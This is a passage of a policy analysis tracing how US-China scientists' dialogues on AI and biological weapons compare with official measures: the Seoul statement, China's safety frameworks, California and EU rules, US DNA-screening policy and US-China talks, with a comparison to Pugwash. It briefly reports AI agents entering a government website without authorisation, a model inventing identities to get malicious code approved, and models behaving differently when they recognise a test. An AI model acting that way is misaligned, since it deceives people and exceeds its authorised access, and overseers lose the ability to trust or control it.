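They also suggest that the safe level for a release depends on how well a society can defend itself. Their framework does not resolve the problem this creates for an international rule. A developer might judge a model safe to publish because its own country screens DNA orders carefully, but people in countries with no screening can download it the same day.

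## Did governments or international bodies write the proposals into rules?

Governments have acted on several of the requests in the joint texts, but mostly for their own reasons. A US policy of November 2026 will require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and California requires them to publish how they manage the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. No government has turned the Beijing red line into a ban. The strongest evidence that the joint texts influenced governments is a ministerial statement from Seoul in May 2024, which China did not sign. It repeats a few words of the Beijing text, but not those about weapons.

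### How to tell influence from coincidence

An official text may resemble a proposal from a dialogue even if the officials found the idea elsewhere. Timing is the easiest check, because a dialogue cannot have inspired a text that came before it. But publication dates can mislead, because ministries draft for months before they publish. Shared wording is better evidence if it is unusual. If both texts use the same clumsy phrase, they probably have a common source, but a shared call for "human control" proves very little. It also helps to know whether the same people worked on both texts and whether the official one cites the dialogue.

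Influence counts as documented here only if an official or an official text credits the dialogue. It counts as plausible if the official text came after the proposal, involved some of the same people or used the same unusual wording, and has no better explanation. Any other resemblance is best treated as coincidence, although officials may sometimes have read the scientists' work without leaving a record of it.

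The main rival explanation is that everyone drew on the same earlier ideas. In September 2023, six months before the Beijing meeting, the developer Anthropic published a policy on models that could "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks. The Beijing line also uses "substantially increase", but without that comparison. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined a class of risky models. One criterion was whether they made it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The preamble to INHR's recommendations, written two years later, has those four verbs in the same order, so in this case the dialogue's wording probably came from a government.

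| Proposal | Nearest official measure | Official text later? | Unusual shared wording? | Same people? | Cites a dialogue? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons assistance | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024, which recognises the risk but bans nothing | Yes | Yes, but not on weapons | Yes | No | Plausible influence on the statement; no ban |
| Registration of large models | US reporting rule, 2023 (revoked); EU duty to notify, 2024 | No, the drafts came first | No | No | No | Coincidence |
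| Mandatory evaluations | EU AI Act, 2024, and its code of practice, 2025 | Only the code | No | Yes | No | Coincidence for the Act, plausible influence on the code |
| Synthesis screening | US policy, November 2026 | Yes, but ordered earlier | No | Yes | None known | Coincidence |
| National contact points | US and Chinese AI safety bodies, 2025 | No | No | In China | No | Coincidence |
| BWC scientific mechanism | None yet; members agreed in 2022 to develop one | No | No | Some | No | Coincidence |

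### Bletchley and Seoul

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The governments wrote that they were especially concerned about the risks of frontier AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", but they did not mention weapons. The Ditchley scientists released their warning about terrorists just before the summit, when diplomats had already negotiated the text and it was too late to affect it. The British hosts already knew about the risks, including biological and chemical weapons, and had published their own paper on them the week before the summit.

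The Seoul statement came on 22 May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. It was supported by 27 countries and the EU. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. The ministers recognised that an AI system could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They referred to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, as the Beijing scientists had, and to UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

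That 2004 resolution requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. It is a more likely source for the sentence than the Beijing statement because it also contains the phrase "means of delivery", which the ministers used. The ministers avoided most of the Beijing text's drafting problems. They specified whose ability mattered, covered production and use as well as design, and did not suggest that software could violate a treaty. But they left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and described a risk without prohibiting anything.

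Another part of the ministers' statement is much closer to the scientists' Beijing statement. The scientists had said that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ministers' list of severe risks included AI systems that replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission". The ministers' drafters could have taken the idea from specialists, who were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, but that would not as easily explain the similar wording about approval.

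Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, also raised the Beijing consensus in the ministers' session at the summit. Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited, and it has published his remarks. Tse urged governments to agree on red lines, test for early warnings, and prepare responses for when a system came close to crossing one. He cited the consensus as an inspiration and gave deception and self-replication as examples of its red lines. He didn't mention its red line on weapons, though he did ask for chemistry to be added to the summit's scientific report, which covered only the misuse of biology. Yoshua Bengio, who had convened the Beijing meeting, chaired that report.

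A speech at the meeting probably came too late to change the statement. But the statement's drafters had had two months to read the Beijing text, and some of the people behind that text were advising the summit. The Beijing text could therefore plausibly have influenced the passage on replication, though the case is weaker for the passage on weapons.

The day before, 16 companies had signed a set of safety commitments negotiated by the British and South Korean governments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below those thresholds. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing statement in March. This may be the closest a Chinese developer has come to accepting a red line of its own. However, the commitments are not legally binding, and they follow the pattern of policies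 that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published.

### What China's official texts contain

Chinese officials had also considered the risk of AI being used to make weapons before the Beijing meeting. At the end of February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services. It advised providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Three of the five Beijing red lines concern the same dangers. The scientists met less than two weeks later, so if either text influenced the other, the committee's probably influenced the scientists'.

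The same committee issued the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Biden's executive order uses the same four verbs, while the Beijing statement has only "design". The next item in the framework, on automatically finding and exploiting software flaws to attack a wide range of targets, also closely follows the next item in the order. The Chinese drafters appear to have worked from the American order rather than from the statement that scientists had signed in Beijing six months earlier.

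They also recommended keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training sets, which the London signatories proposed for open-weight models in 2026. The drafters gave weapons more attention in the second version, from September 2025. They warned that models absorb basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons during training, and that extremists and terrorists could use it to gain the ability to make them, which would undermine existing controls. Some IDAIS participants could have contributed to this change, such as Xue Lan, who has led a government expert committee on AI governance since 2019, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Both versions are guidance and carry no penalties.

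China's diplomatic texts are vaguer. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, calls for risk testing, sharing information about threats, and ways to trace misuse, but it doesn't name any type of weapon. Concordia AI points out that the plan was released under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and that no ministry has taken responsibility for carrying it out. Chinese companies also updated their voluntary safety commitments at the conference, promising to assess the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" without defining them.

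Before the conference, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Hinton later met a vice minister of science. The official accounts omit which dangers they discussed, so the meetings are evidence only that the scientists had good access to senior officials.

A year later, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) asked leading AI companies to give large language models "necessary guardrails" and asked countries to fight the malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The passage on terrorists nearly repeats one in the initiative on AI governance that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, before the Ditchley scientists had published anything.

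### Weapons in American state laws and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the clearest legal definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One way is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is better drafted than the Beijing line because a tester can at least compare a model's help with an expert's, and because it covers releasing a weapon as well as creating one. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk, follow their published plans, and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid models that pose such a risk.

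New York's legislature came closer to adopting a red line. In June 2025 it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm, including through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure rules like California's.

Several IDAIS participants worked on the California laws. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell publicly supported an earlier bill, SB 1047, and an arm of Dan Hendrycks's organisation sponsored it. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had signed the Venice statement earlier that month, then helped lead an expert report that SB 53 drew on. These people would very likely have pressed for such laws without any contact with Chinese scientists. The version of SB 1047 introduced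 in February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting, already contained a clause on weapons of mass destruction.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce large-scale, or "systemic", risks. The Act's open-source exemptions don't cover these models, so Chinese developers that offer open-weight models this capable in the EU must comply too. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do so. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are one of four categories that every signatory must assess. Signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk in advance and promise to proceed with a model only if it stays within them.

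Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups. The code also resembles the safety assurance framework from Venice, under which developers whose models passed a warning threshold would have to justify those models to outsiders. The framework could plausibly have had some influence on this part of the code, but the companies' own policies are at least as good an explanation.

The AI Act's mention of weapons has a different origin. In October 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, published a code of conduct which warned that AI could lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". A recital of the AI Act contains the same words, also without a comma after "design", so the EU's drafters evidently copied them from the G7. The G7 text is older than any of the scientists' statements.

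The registration proposal has a similar history. Biden's order required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold addressed a problem the Beijing scientists had left open, which is that many biological models are small. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, and in June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed registering such models. China has had a register of algorithms since 2022, but it is mainly meant to control services that could influence public opinion. None of these measures came from the dialogues.

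### Synthesis screening

Screening DNA orders is the most concrete request in the joint texts, and the American government had been working on it for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces this work to voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into standards and updated in 2017. The government revised its guidance in 2023 and, under Biden's order, made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14292 halted this and gave officials 90 days to revise the rules. Legis1 (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether they had.

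The new policy finally appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also identify their customers, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

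Outside experts welcomed the policy but found large gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who signed the AIxBio Global Forum's warning, pointed out that an attacker could order fragments below the 50-letter limit from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. NIST must also do a great deal of work quickly, without guaranteed funding.

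The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only federally funded buyers. A company or individual using private money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI and CACDA wanted mandatory screening of orders and customers without that exception, so the United States has adopted their request for only part of the market. It has more fully adopted INHR's request to include desktop machines.

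The policy came out after both joint texts, but Trump had ordered it months before either. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan also called for enforced rather than voluntary screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* cites the plan's description of screening as a critical safeguard. Fear of AI was part of the administration's motive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. But American officials had been hearing about that danger from their own country's agencies, companies and scientists for years.

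Some of the organisations behind the joint texts also campaigned for screening in Washington. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 29 January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill, and NTI endorsed it. Both organisations may well have influenced American policy, but they did not need a dialogue with China to do so. The bill has not passed, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

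Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits the American momentum to biosecurity incidents, industry support and national security concerns in both parties. She works at the Johns Hopkins centre, which endorsed INHR's text, so she had no obvious reason to play down a contribution from the dialogues.

The dialogue with CACDA could still have helped in a way that doesn't appear in official texts. If an American senator worried that strict rules would send customers to Chinese suppliers, a statement supporting mandatory screening from a body close to China's foreign ministry would offer some reassurance. Nobody has reported that this happened.

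China appears to have no equivalent rule. Its Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register certain equipment and biological agents on a controlled list, which might give officials a basis for one. According to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, written before the November policy, no country had passed a law requiring suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act. Once the Parliament and member states agree on a text, it would require suppliers to check sensitive orders and the customers placing them. The Commission published the proposal four days after experts presented INHR's recommendations in Geneva, so the recommendations can hardly have led to it.

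Melissa Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread through the market rather than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. That might bring screening to some Chinese companies sooner than a joint statement would, but it would not reach those that sell only in China. Sentinel Bio, another endorser of INHR's text, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*), so even committed supporters do not expect complete coverage soon.

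### Contact points and scientific advice

INHR asked each government to name an official contact for technical questions about AI and biology. Both the United States and China already had bodies that could take on this work. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department assigned its renamed AI safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test models for risks including biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to be the industry's main point of contact for such tests. China's AI safety institute, a coalition of institutions, had begun work in February 2025. At the 2025 World AI Conference, an official from China's planning agency confirmed that it was set up with government support.

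Three IDAIS signatories help lead the Chinese institute, and the scientists in Venice called for cooperation between national safety authorities five months before it launched. IDAIS may therefore have had some part in its creation, though China also had a simpler motive, since Britain, the United States and others already had such institutes. INHR's request came too late to influence the institute's creation. Neither government is known to have named the kind of contact INHR described, one responsible for both AI and biology.

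Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had already been planning a scientific advisory mechanism for three years when INHR's drafters requested one. They decided to develop it in December 2022, at the same conference that dropped its endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines. They came close to agreement two years later, but the mechanism was still unfinished when INHR's drafters made their request. Support from organisations in rival countries might make it slightly easier to complete.

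AI is now regularly discussed in connection with the Biological Weapons Convention. Lopez Conte (2026) reports in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* that the UN institute UNIDIR has held meetings on scientific advice and practical tools. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any measures to strengthen the treaty must cover risks from AI. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the treaty's working group that AI could dramatically increase the threat of biological weapons, according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* in Hürriyet Daily News. But the treaty's members have not adopted a rule on AI. The American plan for an AI verification system would use AI to enforce the treaty, but it would not prevent chatbots from helping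 terrorists.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw views converging in four areas, which did not include weapons: the promise of AI for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

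The UN resolution that created the Dialogue limits it to non-military uses of AI. That would not rule out a discussion of terrorists, but most of the countries present had more immediate concerns, such as computing power and skills. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, similarly found that many of the previous year's talks on AI and security were still about terms and concerns rather than measures. Lewis considers an international agreement on AI and biological weapons unrealistic, and so far none of these bodies has started to negotiate one.

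Two people who led the Dialogue's work on safety did ask for something close to the scientists' proposals. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, a commentary in the business magazine Fortune, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They urged the UN to build on existing frameworks, including the G7 code and the company commitments from Seoul, but did not list any of the scientists' statements. Their proposal was not a decision of the Dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027, after the Global Call's deadline for agreeing on red lines.

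## Did the dialogues help bring about official US–China talks on AI?

The unofficial dialogues may have supplied part of the agenda for official talks on AI, but the governments' own interests and several alarming events better explain why the talks took place. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another round until September 2026, when they resumed the talks as part of their trade negotiations. Neither government has published an agenda that mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or terrorists, although some experts outside government had recommended starting with those subjects.

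### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first talks when they met in California in November 2023. The Diplomat reported that Jake Sullivan and China's most senior diplomat, Wang Yi, made tentative plans for them in Bangkok in January 2024. The scientists signed the Beijing statement two months later, so it can't have prompted the talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a better candidate because it had been running since 2019, but neither government has credited it.

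The delegations met on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. They apparently meant misuse by the Chinese state at least as much as by terrorists. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for global rules. Neither side's public account mentioned weapons, though officials may have discussed them in private. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

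Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described its purpose broadly, as promoting AI's development and improving its governance. In July, Chow (2026) found in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details.

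The first exchange came on 20 September, at trade talks in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the exchange the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussion of AI had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to tariff negotiators. This was practical because the trade channel was already working, but a trade delegation is less likely to include anyone who knows about pathogens.

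Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then published short texts on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". Officials would exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the texts give no example of a risk or an incident. Xi came closest to the experts' concern when he told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That could include misuse by terrorists, but Xi did not mention them.

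After the same visit, the White House welcomed China's decision to control exports of two more chemicals used to make the drug fentanyl, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has announced anything as specific on AI and weapons.

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The Americans expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These tests could cover whether a model can help with weapons, as many developers' tests do, but Bessent is not reported to have raised the subject.

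Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government has explained what the guardrails are. Trump had been reluctant to add any in September, so even a vague agreement was a change. But he also warned at the summit that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The only detail came from Bessent's remarks on human involvement in military decisions, which concern how armed forces use AI.

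| Meeting | What the governments announced on AI | Biological or other weapons, or non-state actors |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI's risks and governance | No mention; the Americans raised misuse, including by China |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An agreement to hold a dialogue | No mention in the few details announced |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents | No mention; Xi spoke of "misuse or malicious use" |
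| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Guardrails", without details | None reported; Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions |

### The missing November round

In September the two governments promised another exchange. The Chinese text said "in November" and the American text said "by November". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it the next "round". As of 17 November the exchange was still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that a separate round took place.

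The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials may count that as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials might also have met there without announcing it, since the New York exchange received so little publicity. But AsiaOne's account of Bessent's television interview after the trip mentions chip exports, trade and the understanding on military decisions, and no separate AI round. Most likely, no formal round took place in November, though a short announcement from either side could show otherwise.

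The incident channel is in a similar state. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by itself, an official in Washington would presumably use the channel. If a terrorist group in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to plan a biological attack, the developer might never know, and an intelligence service that did know might prefer to keep quiet. The biosecurity experts were most concerned about the second case.

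Expectations for the November round had been modest. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped it would turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue". Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted that too, and a way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents, and thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year.

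### What unofficial experts had asked for

The closest match to the official agenda comes from a dialogue that was mostly about trade and technology. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened its eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Former officials, academics and industry representatives discussed semiconductors, mobile networks and AI. In their joint text, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), they asked the two governments to start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods". Interoperable methods would let each country keep its own tests and still understand the other's results. The participants thought this more realistic in the near term than a single set of standards.

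They also wanted the governments to promote red lines for AI at the UN and elsewhere, and to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They proposed a separate high-level dialogue on losing control of AI, in which leading laboratories and safety experts would take part without pressure from either government.

Their text mentions weapons only once, while explaining a difference in vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The participants noted that Americans mostly use "AI security" to mean chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, and loss of control. A Chinese official who agrees to discuss *anquan* may have different risks in mind. This was useful for officials to know before a meeting, but the participants made no recommendations about weapons.

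Bessent set out the official agenda a year later, in a speech to the same National Committee. It is plausible that the dialogue influenced the agenda, since the unofficial text came first, the same organisation was involved, and both the text and the agenda gave testing a central place. But Bessent is not reported to have credited the dialogue, and the National Committee is a natural audience for any American official speaking about China. Testing was also an obvious topic, since both countries already had official bodies working on it. The official announcements contain nothing like the participants' more demanding proposals, such as the promise about cyberattacks.

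The case that the dialogues influenced the incident channel is weaker. The digital economy group had asked for contact points that would survive changes of government, and Chan had suggested an emergency line. Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, told Zhu after the May summit that the two countries needed emergency channels in case of an AI-enabled attack on critical systems. These proposals all came before September, but Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, so officials would not have needed AI experts to suggest one.

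Officials appear to have ignored the unofficial advice on weapons, at least in public. Two months before Geneva, an article in The Diplomat recommended beginning with tools that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. The experts interviewed for the article wanted rules at the "digital-physical frontier", where a machine turns a digital design into DNA. The article also described how a company showed in 2022 that its molecule generator could propose the nerve agent VX and many other toxic substances, including some that were previously unknown. In 2026, Teng also named biological and chemical risks and attacks by non-state actors.

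Officials may have left these subjects out because nothing had forced them onto the agenda. Chow links the rising concern in both capitals to the April 2026 release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. The presidents agreed to talk the following month. Over the summer, ChinaTechNews reports, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without authorisation, and it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code. A researcher then resigned publicly from Anthropic over the race to build superintelligence, and several heads of AI companies called for stricter regulation. When the governments announced their dialogue and incident channel a few weeks later, there had been no comparable event involving a pathogen.

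### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of scientists' dialogues usually cite the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear weapons, and two years later scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Noema credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and compares them with IDAIS. The article's writer, Nathan Gardels, co-founded the institute that hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so he was partly praising his own guests. The evidence for Pugwash's influence is more mixed when each treaty is considered separately.

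The test ban is the clearest case of an idea passing from a scientists' meeting to a national leader. By 1962 the two governments were stuck on how to detect underground nuclear tests. Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and Moscow regarded them as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake sensors, or "black boxes", which would require far fewer visits by inspectors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations. But the 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests, so the governments never needed the boxes. The Cuban missile crisis, which came between the London meeting and Khrushchev's offer, explains at least as well why the two leaders wanted a treaty.

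The same negotiation also shows how informal contacts can do harm. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, apparently believing the Americans had signalled that they would accept that number. This belief came partly from a conversation between a Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had attended Pugwash before joining the White House. But Washington wanted at least seven. Khrushchev felt deceived, and the talks stalled for months. The conversation did not take place at a Pugwash meeting, but it was the kind of trusted contact that such meetings are meant to create.

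At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences could make both sides less safe, because if one country built them, its rival would build more missiles to get through. The Soviet participants were not persuaded, and in 1967 their prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when the American government put it to him. In 1972, however, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. Some historians give much of the credit to Soviet scientists who had heard the argument repeatedly and brought it home. Others emphasise the high cost of the Soviet system, doubts about whether it worked, and the American decision in 1969 to build a rival one, which gave the Soviets a reason to bargain.

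The closest parallel to today's dialogues involves biological weapons. In the 1960s, Pugwash specialists visited laboratories in several countries to see whether inspection could work. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who took part in Pugwash, knew Henry Kissinger from Harvard, and Kissinger had also attended some Pugwash conferences. When Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, Meselson sent him papers arguing against biological weapons. Nixon renounced them in November 1969, which opened the way to the 1972 treaty. Meselson's influence is well established, but the United States also had a strong interest in the decision, because it already had nuclear weapons and a cheap way to kill large numbers of people was more useful to its weaker enemies.

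Noema's claim about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the weakest on its list. The main obstacle to the treaty was a dispute over West German access to NATO's nuclear weapons, which the governments largely settled themselves. The Nobel committee awarded the 1995 peace prize to Pugwash and its long-serving organiser, Joseph Rotblat, for their efforts to reduce the part nuclear arms play in politics, but its citation did not credit them with any treaty.

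Many contemporaries distrusted the conferences. The Soviet state chose its delegates, and in 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a study that treated the meetings as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gave a more favourable account of scientists' influence on Soviet policy in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argued that outsiders found it hard to reach a Soviet leader, but that a leader who accepted an idea could impose it on the rest of the state. In the American system, scientists could reach many officials, but opponents had many chances to block them. If he is right, the Chinese participants might be effective because they are close to the party-state.

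### Which of those conditions hold now

In the successful Cold War cases, scientists could reach leaders or their advisers. The Chinese side of today's dialogues still has such access, through people such as Xue Lan, who leads a government expert committee. The American side has less access than before. Colin Kahl of the Brookings talks served under Biden, but the dialogues' best-known Western scientists have no comparable role in the Trump administration. According to The Straits Times, the private citizen who accompanied the presidents' meetings in Beijing and Washington was Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

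The black boxes were useful because they addressed a problem on which negotiators were already stuck. Shared testing methods are the nearest equivalent for AI. Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test, and on how to build closed environments that contain them. Both countries face these problems, and neither would have to accept limits to discuss them. On weapons, the most complete proposal is to screen DNA orders, which officials could explain to each other in an afternoon. The Beijing red line would be much less useful to negotiators because it leaves terms undefined.

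Cold War scientists could also explain how a government would check what its rival was doing. Earthquake sensors detect large explosions at a distance, and satellites can count missile silos. Nobody has a comparable method for finding out what an AI model can do or who has a copy. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no," he replied, citing the lack of data and the two countries' different views of the risks. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. That objection is strong against a treaty limiting AI models but weaker against an agreement to exchange warnings.

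A further difficulty is that private developers own most of the leading AI models. A promise by the US or Chinese government has little effect until those developers change what they do, whereas a leader who accepted an argument about nuclear weapons from Pugwash could act on it, because governments owned the weapons. The digital economy group saw this problem and asked for AI companies to take part, so that governments would not talk only to each other.

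Continuity is the condition that holds best. The Brookings and digital economy dialogues have both kept meeting for years, often when officials were barely speaking. But continuity depends on government permission. A Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957, yet China withdrew in the early 1960s and did not return until the 1980s. Beijing could end its scientists' participation in the AI dialogues just as easily.

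Above all, the Cold War agreements came when leaders wanted them. Trump and Xi both seem to want some talks on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". They show less sign of wanting restraint. The US government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days before the summit, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models.

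### Preparation, cover or a source of secrets

The best argument for the unofficial dialogues is that officials rarely have time to prepare for an opportunity they didn't expect. In the 28 months after Geneva, when the governments held no more AI talks, experts from both countries wrote statements on testing, DNA screening and red lines, worked out where their vocabularies differed, and got to know one another. In October 2025 the digital economy participants described Track II as often the only place where Americans and Chinese still had substantive exchanges. When Trump and Xi decided to talk, their officials could draw on existing ideas and on people who knew how the other side would react to them. This argument holds even if the leaders acted because of Mythos or a trade deal, since leaders alarmed into acting still need ideas about what to do.

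This is a reasonable account of how the dialogues could have helped. Its weakness is that the governments took up only two of the simplest ideas, comparing tests and warning each other of incidents, and officials could have thought of both without help. The more specific proposals on biology and DNA have led to nothing in the official talks so far.

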